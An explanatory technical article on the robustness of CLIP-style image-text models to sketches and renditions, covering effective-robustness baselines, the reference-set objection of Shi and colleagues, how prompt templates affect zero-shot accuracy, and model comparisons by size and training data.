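$$\beta(x)=\mathrm{expit}\big(w\,\mathrm{logit}(x)+b\big),\qquad \mathrm{expit}(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The expit function, the inverse of the logit, turns the result back into an accuracy. A standard model on the line has an effective robustness of zero, however large its drop in accuracy. A model that is more accurate than the line predicts has a positive one.

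A simplified version of the calculation uses only two standard networks from the table above. ResNet-50 scores 92.1% and 36.1%, with logits of 2.456 and −0.571. ResNet-152 scores 93.2% and 41.3%, with logits of 2.618 and −0.352. The line through these two points has a slope of about 1.356 and an intercept of about −3.902, and gives the following expected values for two of the other networks.

| ResNet-50 variant | Photographs | Expected on ImageNet-R | Actual | Effective robustness in points |
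|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 92.0% | 35.7% | 46.8% | +11.1 |
| Adversarial training | 74.9% | 8.2% | 31.4% | +23.2 |

For the first network, Taori and colleagues obtain 10.2 points from their full set of standard models, close to the result from the line through two networks. The second value is less certain because it requires extending that line far below the two networks that define it. But Taori and colleagues also report 22.7 points on ImageNet-R for a different adversarially trained network, the highest value among models without extra training data.

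So effective robustness favours adversarial training as well, for a better reason than the gap does. An ordinary network that got only 74.9% of the photographs right would be expected to do very badly on renditions, and this one does much better than that. It is still worse on renditions than the ResNet-50 it started from. For this reason Taori and colleagues add relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the shifted test that a method brings about:

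$$\tau(f')=B(f')-B(f)$$

Here $f$ is the original model and $f'$ is the version with the method added. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 in the table has a relative robustness of 31.4 − 36.1 = −4.7 points, while DeepAugment and AugMix give +10.7. Taori and colleagues consider a method useful only if effective and relative robustness are both positive. Adversarial training can pass this test, as the network with 22.7 points of effective robustness also had a relative robustness of 5.7.

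Effective robustness is specific to a test set. DeepAugment has it on ImageNet-R but not on ImageNetV2, the replication of ImageNet by Recht and colleagues, or on ObjectNet, a collection of everyday objects in varied scenes, so a high value on ImageNet-R doesn't mean a model will handle every kind of change in images.

### Why the line is a reasonable baseline

The case for $\beta$ depends on how closely ordinary networks follow the line, and on ImageNetV2 they follow it almost perfectly. Taori and colleagues found that changing a network's architecture made little difference beyond what its standard accuracy predicted. Networks they trained on as little as one thirty-second of ImageNet were less accurate on both ImageNet and ImageNetV2, but they stayed on the same line. The line seems to depend more on the kind of data a network learned from than on the network's design or the amount of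 data.

The method fails when the relation between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the test set changes sharply at some point. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, and models weaker than a ResNet-50 score barely above chance on it. Above that level, each extra point on ImageNet brings at least 8 points on ImageNet-A, so a single line can't describe both groups of models. Neither ImageNet-R nor ImageNet-Sketch consists of images chosen for a model's errors, and Taori and colleagues found that both sets follow the general pattern of the other natural shifts.

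They also treat equal accuracy on both tests as the ideal because people have checked the images and labels. But these sets contain label errors, drawings of near-identical dog breeds and duplicated sketches, so even a perfect classifier may fall slightly short of equal accuracy. These faults affect effective robustness less than the plain gap because they also lower the standard models' scores.

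### Two models with the same ImageNet accuracy

CLIP's developers compared their best model with a ResNet-101 that has the same accuracy on ImageNet, so the comparison needs no fitted line.

| | ResNet-101 | CLIP ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | CLIP's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 76.2% | 76.2% | 0 |
| ImageNet-Sketch, 1,000 classes | 25.2% | 60.2% | 35.0 |
| ImageNet-R, 200 classes | 37.7% | 88.9% | 51.2 |

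On ImageNet-Sketch, CLIP does better than ResNet-101 on every measure. ResNet-101 loses 51.0 points and keeps 33% of its accuracy, while CLIP loses 16.0 points and keeps 79%. CLIP's loss is 69% smaller. CLIP's developers report a reduction of up to 75% for their models, averaged over seven shifted datasets.

The two models have the same ImageNet accuracy $A$, so they have the same expected accuracy $\beta(A)$, which cancels when one model's effective robustness $\rho$ is subtracted from the other's. CLIP's effective robustness on ImageNet-Sketch is therefore 35.0 points higher than ResNet-101's, whatever the slope and intercept of the line. ResNet-101 is a standard model and should lie near the line, so CLIP's effective robustness is about 35 points.

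This shortcut is less safe for ImageNet-R. The line for that test uses accuracy on the 200 matched classes, and two models with the same accuracy on all 1,000 classes may differ on those 200. With the simplified line above, if CLIP scores 92.1% on the matched photographs, its predicted accuracy on ImageNet-R is 36.1% and its effective robustness is 52.8 points. If it scores 95%, its predicted accuracy is 52.3% and its effective robustness is 36.6 points. A difference of about 3 points on the photographs changes effective robustness by about 16 points because the logit scale stretches accuracies near 100%.

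Even the lower value is large, given that the best result on ImageNet-R that Taori and colleagues found before CLIP, from a model trained on far more images than ImageNet contains, was 29.1 points. CLIP has a real advantage over ordinary ImageNet networks on both sets, but its 51-point lead on ImageNet-R is a difference in accuracy and may overstate its effective robustness.

The comparison also doesn't show why CLIP does better, because the two models differ in size, architecture, training data and training method. CLIP's developers caution that any of several features could be responsible.

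### The choice of reference test set

All of these comparisons use accuracy on ImageNet photographs as the reference. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) argue in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that this favours models trained on other data. A network trained on ImageNet does best on ImageNet's own validation photographs, so its reference accuracy is high and the line predicts a high accuracy on the shifted test. For a CLIP-style model trained on web images, ImageNet photographs differ slightly from the training data. Its reference accuracy is therefore lower, the line predicts a lower accuracy on the shifted test, and the same result on that test counts as a surplus over the prediction.

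Shi and colleagues demonstrated the effect by changing the reference. They compared standard ImageNet networks with CLIP-style models trained on YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million image-text pairs from Flickr, and used ImageNetV2 as the shifted test. The YFCC models appeared more robust when ImageNet was the reference, but with the same models and the same ImageNetV2 scores, the ImageNet networks appeared more robust when the reference was a test set drawn from YFCC.

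Their remedy is to use both reference sets at once. For a model with accuracy $x$ on one and $y$ on the other, the expected accuracy becomes

$$\beta(x,y)=\mathrm{expit}\big(w_x\,\mathrm{logit}(x)+w_y\,\mathrm{logit}(y)+b\big)$$

The line becomes a plane with a separate slope for each reference set. Effective robustness is still the actual accuracy minus the expected accuracy, so a model now counts as robust only if its accuracy on the shifted test is higher than expected from its accuracy on both reference sets.

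To fit the plane, Shi and colleagues needed many models with different combinations of the two accuracies, so they trained networks on varying fractions of ImageNet, on fractions of a web collection, and on mixtures of the two. The web collections were YFCC and 15 million pairs from LAION, a public collection of web images with captions. Neither has class labels, so they matched captions automatically to ImageNet class names and set aside a balanced sample as the reference test. They compared only classes that occurred in all the tests.

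The comparison between ImageNet and LAION used 107 models. A fit with ImageNet accuracy as the only reference explained 22% of the variation in accuracy on ImageNet-R and 28% on ImageNet-Sketch. The plane, which uses accuracy on both ImageNet and LAION, explained 98% and 94%. It also reduced the average error from 9.23 to 1.32 points on ImageNet-R and from 7.90 to 2.10 points on ImageNet-Sketch.

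The next table gives the average effective robustness, in points, of three groups of models. Shi and colleagues fitted the baselines to the first two groups and to models trained on mixed data. They downloaded the third group, CLIP-style models from the OpenCLIP project, and did not use it in the fit.

| Models | ImageNet-R, one reference | ImageNet-R, two references | ImageNet-Sketch, one reference | ImageNet-Sketch, two references |
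|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 trained on ImageNet | −9.45 | −0.54 | −7.63 | −0.72 |
| 14 CLIP-style, trained on LAION | 9.48 | −0.65 | 8.71 | −1.10 |
| Downloaded CLIP-style, trained on LAION | 39.80 | 7.49 | 38.92 | −1.31 |

The ImageNet networks have negative values in the one-reference columns because Shi and colleagues drew the line through all 107 models, whereas Taori and colleagues used only standard ImageNet networks. The gap between the first two groups is therefore more informative than either value alone. With one reference, the LAION models led by 18.9 points on ImageNet-R and 16.3 on ImageNet-Sketch. With two, they trailed by 0.1 and 0.4 points. Models trained on YFCC had a small advantage with one reference, and the second reduced it from 3.44 to 1.07 points on ImageNet-R and from 1.90 to 0.89 on ImageNet-Sketch.

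### How far the objection reaches

Adding a second predictor improves any fit to some extent, so the better fit to the 107 models isn't conclusive. The downloaded models are a stricter test because they weren't used to fit the plane. The plane accounts for their entire advantage of 38.92 points on ImageNet-Sketch, but leaves 7.49 points unexplained on ImageNet-R, several times the typical error of the fit. Most of their apparent robustness disappears, but some of it may be real on paintings, toys and other renditions.

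A more serious difficulty is that the LAION reference test includes some drawings, cartoons and product pictures, because its images come from the open web, where these are common. This weakens the assumption by Shi and colleagues that ImageNet, YFCC and LAION images are fairly similar to one another compared with the images in a set such as ImageNet-Sketch. A model's accuracy on the LAION test partly measures how well it recognises drawings, so subtracting the accuracy that this score predicts on a shifted test set removes some of the ability that the researcher wants to measure. Shi and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that the shifted test sets may be more familiar to models trained on large web collections. How far their result can be trusted depends on how closely the training data resembles those test sets.

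The two baselines are also useful for different purposes. Someone labeling a collection of sketches will get 25% right with the ResNet-101 and 60% with the best CLIP model, whichever reference is used. The second reference matters for judging whether CLIP's way of learning gives it a general ability to cope with unfamiliar images. The results of Shi and colleagues suggest that CLIP's accuracy on renditions is mostly what one would expect from its accuracy on images like those it learned from.

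Crabbé and colleagues note this finding but keep ImageNet as their only reference because they are studying shifts away from ImageNet specifically. With this reference, they consider the advantage of most zero-shot CLIP models beyond doubt. They report both effective robustness and the ratio of accuracies. Zero-shot CLIP models rank highest on both measures, followed by CLIP models that they fine-tuned on ImageNet, and then by networks trained only on ImageNet labels.

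Nobody outside OpenAI can carry out the two-reference calculation for the company's own CLIP models, because it requires a test set drawn from their training data, which OpenAI has not released. The models' leads of 35 and 51 points over ResNet-101 therefore remain uncorrected. Results from the downloaded LAION models, the closest available substitute, suggest that a correction would remove most of the advantage.

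## How the wording of prompts changes the score

A zero-shot score depends on the text as well as the model. With the same weights, CLIP's ViT-B/16 classifies 73.8% of ImageNet-R correctly using one plain sentence per class, and 77.3% using a larger set of hand-written sentences. A network trained on labelled photographs has no prompts to vary, because its classifier is part of its weights. A CLIP accuracy therefore applies only to a particular combination of model, class names and templates.

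### Averaging many sentences

No single sentence suits both photographs and drawings. In prompt ensembling, the user puts each class name into many templates, encodes all the sentences and averages the resulting vectors. With $P$ templates, and $w_{p,k}$ as the unit vector for class *k* in template *p*, the class vector is

$$\bar w_k=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}w_{p,k}$$

A picture's similarity to this average equals the average of its similarities to the separate sentences:

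$$u\cdot\bar w_k=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}u\cdot w_{p,k}$$

Averaging the vectors therefore gives the same result as running $P$ classifiers and averaging their scores, but with much less computation. With 80 templates and 1,000 classes, the text encoder processes 80,000 sentences once, and each picture needs only 1,000 comparisons. Users often scale the average back to length 1. Without that step, a class whose sentence vectors point in scattered directions gets a shorter average vector, so its scores are closer to zero for every picture.

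The invented drawing of a dog from the first section had a similarity of 0.22 to "a photo of a dog" and 0.23 to "a photo of a cat", so the classifier chose cat. Suppose its similarities to "a sketch of a dog" and "a sketch of a cat" are 0.30 and 0.27. Averaging the two similarities for each class gives 0.26 for dog and 0.25 for cat, so the classifier correctly chooses dog.

The second template helps here only because it raises the score for "dog" more than the score for "cat". A word that raised every class's score equally would not change their ranking, which is one reason to expect modest gains from naming a picture's style in the prompt.

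### OpenAI's 80 templates

OpenAI publishes the prompts behind its CLIP scores. Its file *Prompts for Image Classification* lists class names and templates for 26 datasets, and refers readers to a separate notebook for ImageNet and its shifted test sets. The commonly used ImageNet list has 80 templates. Of these, 46 describe photographs, such as "a blurry photo of a {}" or "itap of a {}" (internet shorthand for "I took a picture"). The other 34 name a rendition, in 17 pairs that differ only in the article, such as "a tattoo of a {}" and "a tattoo of the {}".

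These 17 renditions closely match the image search terms that Hendrycks and colleagues used to collect ImageNet-R. Of the 15 terms they list, 13 have a counterpart among the templates: art, cartoon, drawing, embroidery, graffiti, origami, painting, plastic, plush, sculpture, tattoo, toy and video game. The other two search terms are "graphics" and "pattern". The templates' other four words are doodle, rendering, sketch and rendition. "A sketch of a {}" is nearly the query that Wang's group used to find the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch.

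In *A Simple Zero-shot Prompt Weighting Technique to Improve Prompt Ensembling* (2023), Allingham, Ren and colleagues describe the hand-written prompts as the product of a year of manual tuning on labelled validation data. ImageNet-R appeared in 2020, the year before CLIP. OpenAI's researchers very probably had ImageNet-R in mind when they wrote some of the templates, because the wording overlaps.

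CLIP was not trained on ImageNet-R's labelled images, but the people who wrote the classifier's prompts apparently knew which kinds of pictures to expect. A ResNet-101 trained on photographs is given no such information. This matters most for the claim that CLIP copes with changes nobody anticipated. It matters less to someone sorting a collection of tattoos, who already knows that they are tattoos and has good reason to say so in the prompt.

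### One template or eighty

Allingham and colleagues measured how much the text is worth by testing the same ViT-B/16 with different prompts.

| Text given to CLIP ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class name alone | 63.92% | 44.15% | 74.94% |
| "A photo of {}." | 66.36% | 45.82% | 73.77% |
| Hand-written templates, averaged | 68.27% | 47.60% | 77.32% |
| Pool of 247 templates, averaged | 67.61% | 46.89% | 77.35% |
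| Templates selected automatically from the pool | 68.61% | 47.98% | 77.60% |

Replacing the single template with the ensemble of hand-written templates adds 1.9 points on ImageNet, 1.8 on ImageNet-Sketch and 3.6 on ImageNet-R. The ensemble does not narrow the gap between photographs and sketches, which is 20.5 points with the single template and 20.7 with the ensemble. ImageNet-R gains more, partly because the single template works poorly there. Adding "a photo of" to the bare class name lowers accuracy on ImageNet-R by 1.2 points.

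The same words raise accuracy on sketches by 1.7 points, even though a sketch isn't a photo either. Allingham and colleagues suggest that templates help because captions on the web are seldom a single word, so a full sentence is closer to what the text encoder learned from. On ImageNet-Sketch, where the classifier has to separate 1,000 names, that benefit may outweigh the harm from the false description, but it may not on ImageNet-R, which has 200 fairly distinct names.

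The pool of 247 templates includes many written for satellite images, textures and other unrelated datasets, but averaging all 247 works as well on ImageNet-R as the dedicated set does, so the irrelevant templates evidently do little harm.

Papers don't always name the prompts behind a baseline, and the same model can appear with two different scores. *One Last Attention for Your Vision-Language Model* (Chen, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's ViT-B/16 scores 48.3% on ImageNet-Sketch and 77.7% on ImageNet-R in one table, but 46.09% and 73.98% in another. A footnote attributes the difference to the prompts but does not say what they were. The lower scores almost certainly come from a single template and the higher ones from a set of hand-written prompts, because they are within 0.3 and 0.7 points, respectively, of Allingham and colleagues' results for those two kinds of prompt.

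Differences of a few tenths of a point mean little. Allingham and colleagues give 66.92% in their introduction and 66.36% in their results for the same template on ImageNet. But a difference of 3.7 points on ImageNet-R can make a new method look better than it is. One method in the second table, which adjusts the prompt for each test picture, scores 77.06%, which is 3 points above CLIP in that table but slightly below unmodified CLIP in the first.

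Prompt wording changes CLIP's scores by 2 to 4 points, a small part of its lead over ordinary networks. With bare class names and no template, CLIP ViT-B/16 scores 44.15% on ImageNet-Sketch and 74.94% on ImageNet-R. ResNet-101 scores 25.2% and 37.7%, although it is 12 points better than this CLIP model on ImageNet.

### The same text for every model

One way to make a comparison fair is to give all the models the same prompts. *Clipstral* (2026) presents an image, video and text encoder from the French company Mistral and compares it with 14 others, still using CLIP's prompt ensembles for every image classification test. Some of the newer models also accept an instruction along with the text or picture. For these, the paper tests both a neutral instruction, "Represent the user's input", and instructions written for each task. The task-specific instructions do better on average, and the main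 tables report those results.

Shared prompts aren't perfectly neutral either, because they were tuned for CLIP. Allingham and colleagues also tested LiT, a family of Google models whose text encoder learns to match a fixed image encoder. The largest LiT model is less sensitive to wording, as its best and worst scores on ImageNet-R among the first three options in the table differ by only 1.1 points, against 3.6 for CLIP. But replacing the hand-written set with automatically selected templates raised its ImageNet-Sketch score by 0.71 points, nearly twice CLIP's gain of 0.38.

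### Class names

The class name contributes far more to accuracy than the words around it. Gare, Shi and colleagues (2026) show this with CLIP's ResNet-50 in *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names*. A common technique adds a language model's description of each class to the prompt, as in "strawberry, which is a small, red fruit". With such prompts, CLIP reaches 59.5% on ImageNet, compared with 15.5% with the descriptions alone. The text encoder must also have learned the class name. Zero-shot CLIP gets only about 3% right on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs labelled with scientific names.

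The choice of class names is part of the classifier. OpenAI's prompt file pairs every list of templates with a list of class names, and for a facial expression dataset it gives some classes several names.

Editing a class name to fit ImageNet's photographs can lower the score on a test set whose makers searched for images by the original name. Most drawings in ImageNet-Sketch's "pirate ship" class probably show people, so a classifier using the name "pirate" could get them right, while one using the better name "pirate ship" would tend to get them wrong. One class of about 50 drawings can change the overall score by at most 0.1 percentage points, and the combined effect of all such edits on the two test sets is unclear.

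### Templates that name the style

OpenAI's list includes prompts for both photographs and renditions, so that one set can serve every test. A user who knows the style of the images in advance can name it in the prompt. *PETR* (2026), a method for combining prompts, has separate templates for each dataset. Those for ImageNet-R include "a cartoon {}" and "the embroidered {}", and the two for ImageNet-Sketch are "a sketch of a {}" and "a black and white drawing of a {}". The second ImageNet-Sketch template almost exactly describes the search settings used to collect that test set. For photographs, the method uses a well-known subset of seven OpenAI templates, three of which name renditions (origami, art and video games).

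*Meta-Prompting for Automating Zero-shot Visual Recognition with LLMs* (2024) uses a language model to write the prompts. The model receives a description of ImageNet-R that lists its styles, from graffiti to plush objects, and writes prompts about how each class looks in those styles, such as what an embroidered version looks like. No person tunes the wording, but the description still contains what the dataset's makers said about it.

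Allingham and colleagues go a step further and let the pictures determine the style. They score each of the 247 templates in four steps:

1. For every test picture, they compute its similarity to each class sentence that the template produces.
2. They subtract an average similarity that each sentence gets from random web images and from the test pictures as a whole. Without this correction, templates that mention a person score highly on ImageNet, because "person" is a common word in captions.
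3. They take the highest corrected similarity for each picture and average these over all the pictures.
4. They turn the scores into weights, or keep only the templates that stand out.

On ImageNet-R, the ten best templates include "a drawing of a {}", "a embroidered {}" and "a painting of a {}". The method needs no labels, but it needs a collection of test images. It identifies the right styles, but the weighted average beats the hand-written set by only 0.33 points on each of the two test sets, probably because OpenAI's 34 rendition templates already supply most of the same information.

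### Describing the shift in words

Gare and colleagues use a similar idea to describe how one set of pictures differs from another. They start with a large pool of attributes, words such as "gray" or "striped", and encode each one without a class name. For an image vector $v$ and an attribute vector $t_j$, the attribute's score is the cosine similarity times 100. The change in an attribute between ImageNet and a shifted test set is then

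$$\Delta_j=\operatorname*{mean}_{v\,\in\,\text{shifted set}}100\cos(v,t_j)\;-\operatorname*{mean}_{v\,\in\,\text{ImageNet}}100\cos(v,t_j)$$

A positive $\Delta_j$ means that the attribute fits the new pictures better than it fits ImageNet's. On ImageNet-Sketch, the attributes that rise most include "colorless", "gray", "cartoon" and "digital", while names of colours fall. On ImageNet-R, "cartoon", "painting" and "tattooed" rise. These changes match how the two sets were built, so the method passes an easy check. But it measures the pictures through CLIP, so it would miss any change that CLIP's encoders don't capture.

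They then put the five attributes that rise most for each test set into the template "A {attribute} photo of a {class}" and average the five sentences. The table gives the results for CLIP's ResNet-50. ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-A consist of photographs.

| Template | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class name alone | 31.57% | 58.18% | 49.39% | 20.92% |
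| "A photo of a {class}." | 33.30% | 56.20% | 51.34% | 21.61% |
| With the five rising attributes | 35.31% | 59.29% | 52.10% | 22.58% |

Gare and colleagues emphasise a gain of 3.7 points on ImageNet-Sketch over the bare class name. Over the usual "a photo of a" template, the gain is 2.0 points on ImageNet-Sketch and 3.1 on ImageNet-R. The attributes also add 0.8 and 1.0 points on the two sets of photographs, where the style hardly changes. Those smaller gains may come from averaging five sentences instead of using one, and a control with five arbitrary words would have tested this. If they do, naming the style adds roughly 1 point on sketches and 2 on renditions.

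The bare class name scores higher than "a photo of a" on ImageNet-R and lower on ImageNet-Sketch, as it did for ViT-B/16, so this pattern isn't specific to one CLIP model.

Gare and colleagues argue that descriptions written from the class name alone mislead a classifier when the style changes. For example, a language model describes strawberries as red, but the strawberries in ImageNet-Sketch are colourless. Their results support this only in part. Adding such descriptions to the class name lowers accuracy on ImageNet-R from 58.1% to 57.3%, but raises it on ImageNet-Sketch from 31.6% to 33.8%, even though the colours in the descriptions are wrong for sketches. In a wider test of 84 zero-shot models, Tu, Deng and Gedeon (*Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, 2024) found that prompts written by a language model improved overall accuracy, but that changing the prompts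 did not alter the models' robustness to particular factors such as pose or size.

Gare and colleagues got their best scores, 36.0% on ImageNet-Sketch and 60.4% on ImageNet-R, by combining the style words with 100 attributes for each class. They chose these attributes with the help of labelled ImageNet photographs, so the results are not strictly zero-shot.

Five style words that a program picked from unlabelled pictures score almost as well as OpenAI's long list of templates, which took a year to tune by hand. Over the four test sets in the table, the template with the five words averages 42.3%, against 40.6% for "a photo of a". Allingham and colleagues report 42.5% for the hand-written templates with the same ResNet-50 and test sets.

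## Which models lose least

Among the CLIP-style models compared below, the largest version of Google's SigLIP 2 loses the least accuracy on drawings. It classifies 85.0% of ImageNet's photographs correctly and 77.4% of the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch, a drop of 7.6 points. OpenAI's best model of 2021 dropped 16.0 points, and a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet labels dropped 51.0. The leading models all score between 95% and 97% on ImageNet-R, so that test now barely distinguishes them.

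### Scores since 2021

Most of the scores in the table come from *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a family of image encoders from Meta and compared them with their strongest rivals. Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) trained the LAION ViT-H/14 in *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, and the same project announced the ViT-G/14 in *Reaching 80% Zero-Shot Accuracy with OpenCLIP*. The scores for OpenAI's ViT-B/32 come from *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024), by a different group from the one that built ImageNet-Sketch. OpenAI reported the scores for its ViT-L/14.

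| Model | Year | Parameters in image encoder | Training pairs | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | Drop on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-B/32 | 2021 | 0.09 billion | 0.4 billion | 63.4% | 69.3% | 42.4% | 21.0 |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | 2021 | 0.3 billion | 0.4 billion | 76.2% | 88.9% | 60.2% | 16.0 |
| BASIC (Google) | 2021 | 2.4 billion | 6.6 billion | 85.7% | 95.7% | 76.1% | 9.6 |
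| CoCa (Google) | 2022 | 1.0 billion | 4.8 billion | 86.3% | 96.5% | 77.6% | 8.7 |
| LAION ViT-H/14 | 2022 | 0.6 billion | 2.3 billion | 78.0% | 89.3% | 66.6% | 11.4 |
| LAION ViT-G/14 | 2023 | 1.8 billion | 2.3 billion | 80.1% | 92.1% | 68.9% | 11.2 |
| DFN-H (Apple) | 2023 | 0.6 billion | 5 billion | 84.3% | 93.6% | 73.3% | 11.0 |
| InternVL-C | 2023 | 5.5 billion | 5 billion | 83.2% | 95.7% | 74.3% | 8.9 |
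| EVA-CLIP 18B | 2024 | 17.5 billion | 2 billion | 83.8% | 95.7% | 74.7% | 9.1 |
| SigLIP 2 g-opt (Google) | 2025 | 1.1 billion | 10 billion | 85.0% | 96.6% | 77.4% | 7.6 |
| Perception Encoder G (Meta) | 2025 | 1.9 billion | 5.4 billion | 85.4% | 96.5% | 76.5% | 8.9 |

The table has no column for the drop on ImageNet-R because these sources don't report ImageNet accuracy on only the classes that the two datasets share. Encoders such as Mistral's Clipstral have come out since Bolya and colleagues made their comparison, so the highest scores in the table may no longer be records.

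A difference of half a point between two rows of the table means little, because the groups did not all test in the same way. Wang and colleagues averaged 80 templates, and Cherti and colleagues averaged sets of prompts from earlier papers. Bolya and colleagues took many scores from the models' developers and tested SigLIP 2 themselves where Google had not published a result. Image size also varies, from 224 pixels a side for several models to 576 for CoCa. InternVL's documentation lists InternVL-C at 95.5% on ImageNet-R and 73.9% on ImageNet-Sketch, 0.2 and 0.4 points below the figures in the table.

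Some papers change the prompt template between test sets. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) uses "This is a photo of a" for ImageNet and "This is a sketch of a" for ImageNet-Sketch. A drop calculated from such scores reflects both the change in images and the change in prompt.

### How much room is left

SigLIP 2 gets 3.4% of ImageNet-R wrong, or about 1,000 of the 30,000 images, so its drop is at most 3.4 points. BASIC had reached 95.7% by 2021, and the best score has risen by less than one point since. Some of the remaining errors must involve the near-identical dog breeds. Scores on ImageNet-R are now so close to the ceiling that they are little help in judging which of two strong models handles renditions better.

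Models have more room to improve on ImageNet-Sketch than on ImageNet-R. SigLIP 2 misclassifies 22.6% of ImageNet-Sketch, about 11,500 drawings. Its accuracy there is 7.6 points lower than on ImageNet, a drop slightly less than half that of OpenAI's best model and 15% of ResNet-101's.

Wrong labels could account for part of the remaining drop. In Guo's audit, 34% of the sketches that a CLIP model persistently misclassified had a wrong label. If the same share of SigLIP 2's errors on sketches were label errors, they would account for 7.7 points, as much as the entire drop. This is only a rough estimate, because Guo's sketches were specially selected and SigLIP 2 also loses points to wrong labels on ImageNet's photographs. Correcting the photograph labels too would widen the gap again.

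The best scores on sketches have also stopped rising. CoCa reached 77.6% in 2022, slightly above both leading models of 2025. BASIC and CoCa were trained partly on JFT-3B, a private Google image collection that Bolya and colleagues suspect is tuned for ImageNet. Models trained without it have since caught up with these two but not passed them. Label errors and ambiguous drawings may be starting to limit the score, or developers may have aimed at other tests.

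### Size

Comparing models of different sizes only makes sense if they were trained on the same data. Cherti and colleagues trained five models of different sizes on LAION-2B, the 2.3 billion English image-text pairs in a larger public collection. The parameter counts below include both the image and text encoders, and the number of pairs seen includes repeats.

| Image encoder | Parameters | Pairs seen in training | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | Drop on sketches |
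|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 151 million | 34 billion | 66.5% | 76.5% | 53.7% | 12.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 150 million | 34 billion | 70.2% | 80.6% | 56.1% | 14.1 |
| ViT-L/14 | 428 million | 34 billion | 75.2% | 87.4% | 63.3% | 11.9 |
| ViT-H/14 | 986 million | 34 billion | 78.0% | 89.3% | 66.6% | 11.4 |
| ViT-g/14 | 1.37 billion | 13 billion | 76.7% | 88.7% | 65.2% | 11.4 |

From ViT-B/32 to ViT-H/14, accuracy rises by 11.5 points on ImageNet and by 12.9 on both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, so the drop from ImageNet to ImageNet-Sketch shrinks by only 1.4 points. On the logit scale that Taori and colleagues use for effective robustness, accuracy rises by 0.58 on ImageNet and 0.54 on ImageNet-Sketch. A larger model recognises more sketches mainly because it is more accurate overall.

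ViT-g/14 is larger than ViT-H/14 but scores lower, probably because it was trained on far fewer pairs. Size also helps less when the dataset is small. When Cherti and colleagues increased training from 13 to 34 billion pairs, counting repeats, ViT-L/14 gained 0.9 points on ImageNet with a dataset of 400 million pairs and 2.1 points with LAION-2B.

ViT-B/16 has as many parameters as ViT-B/32 but needs nearly three times the computation because its patches are smaller. The smaller patches helped photographs more than sketches in the LAION models but helped sketches slightly more in OpenAI's models, so the two pairs don't support a general rule about patch size.

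Cherti and colleagues also fitted a power law to the results,

$$E=k\,C^{-s}$$

where $E$ is the error rate, $C$ the total computation spent on training, and $k$ and $s$ are constants that the fit determines. For the LAION models, $s$ was 0.11 on ImageNet and 0.13 on the average of five shifted sets, which include ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. Ten times the computation therefore cuts errors by about 22% on ImageNet and 26% on the shifted sets. For OpenAI's models the exponents were 0.16 and 0.24, which correspond to cuts of 31% and 42%.

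The steeper curve doesn't show that OpenAI's models improve faster on renditions, because it was fitted to three models and three of the five shifted sets contain photographs. The scaling law did predict ImageNet accuracy well. Cherti and colleagues forecast 80.5% for a ViT-G/14 that had processed 34 billion pairs, and the one LAION later trained reached 80.1%.

Model size is a poor predictor of accuracy on sketches when models are trained on different data. EVA-CLIP 18B has an image encoder 16 times as large as SigLIP 2's, but it is 2.7 points less accurate.

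### Equal on photographs, unequal on drawings

The effect of training data is clearest in two ViT-B/32 models. OpenAI trained one on its private set of 400 million image-text pairs, and the OpenCLIP project trained the other on LAION-400M, a public set of 407 million. Counting repeats, each was trained on about 13 billion pairs. On ImageNet, OpenAI's model scores 63.4% and the LAION model 62.9%, but on ImageNet-Sketch, OpenAI's model scores 42.3% and the LAION model 49.4%.

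The LAION model is 7.1 points better on drawings and half a point worse on photographs. Its accuracy drops 13.6 points from photographs to drawings, compared with 21.1 for OpenAI's model. Changing only the training set therefore changed the drop by 7.5 points, whereas the drop varied by 1.4 points across model sizes from ViT-B/32 to ViT-H/14.

That gap is too large to come from chance or small differences in procedure. When Cherti and colleagues trained the same ViT-B/32 twice with identical settings, the two copies scored 63.28% and 63.67% on ImageNet. The half-point difference between the OpenAI and LAION models is barely larger. The LAION model was trained with a larger batch, but in control experiments batch size changed ImageNet accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.5 points.

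Copies of test images in the training data are another possible cause. Cherti and colleagues searched LAION-400M for test images using perceptual hashing, which gives similar pictures the same short code. They found matches for 5.15% of ImageNet-Sketch and 3.80% of ImageNet-R, against about 1% of ImageNet. Some matches were false, since the method tends to confuse drawings on plain backgrounds. When they removed the matching images from the tests, ViT-H/14's accuracy went from 66.57% to 66.59% on ImageNet-Sketch and from 89.32% to 89.21% on ImageNet-R. The check covers only near-copies, so it would not detect many other drawings in the training data.

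Outside ImageNet, the LAION model does better than OpenAI's on some tests and worse on others. It scores 79.2% to OpenAI's 59.7% on a test of car models, but 3 points lower on satellite images. Differences in the subjects and styles that the two training collections cover seem to explain this pattern better than a general difference in robustness.

### Architecture

Wang and colleagues compared networks trained on ImageNet labels with OpenAI's CLIP models of the same basic design.

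| Architecture | Training | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | Drop on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | 76.1% | 35.1% | 22.2% | 53.9 |
| ResNet-50 | CLIP | 59.9% | 60.5% | 35.5% | 24.4 |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet labels | 76.2% | 37.7% | 25.2% | 51.0 |
| ResNet-101 | CLIP | 62.3% | 68.0% | 41.1% | 21.2 |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet labels | 78.7% | 44.7% | 32.6% | 46.2 |
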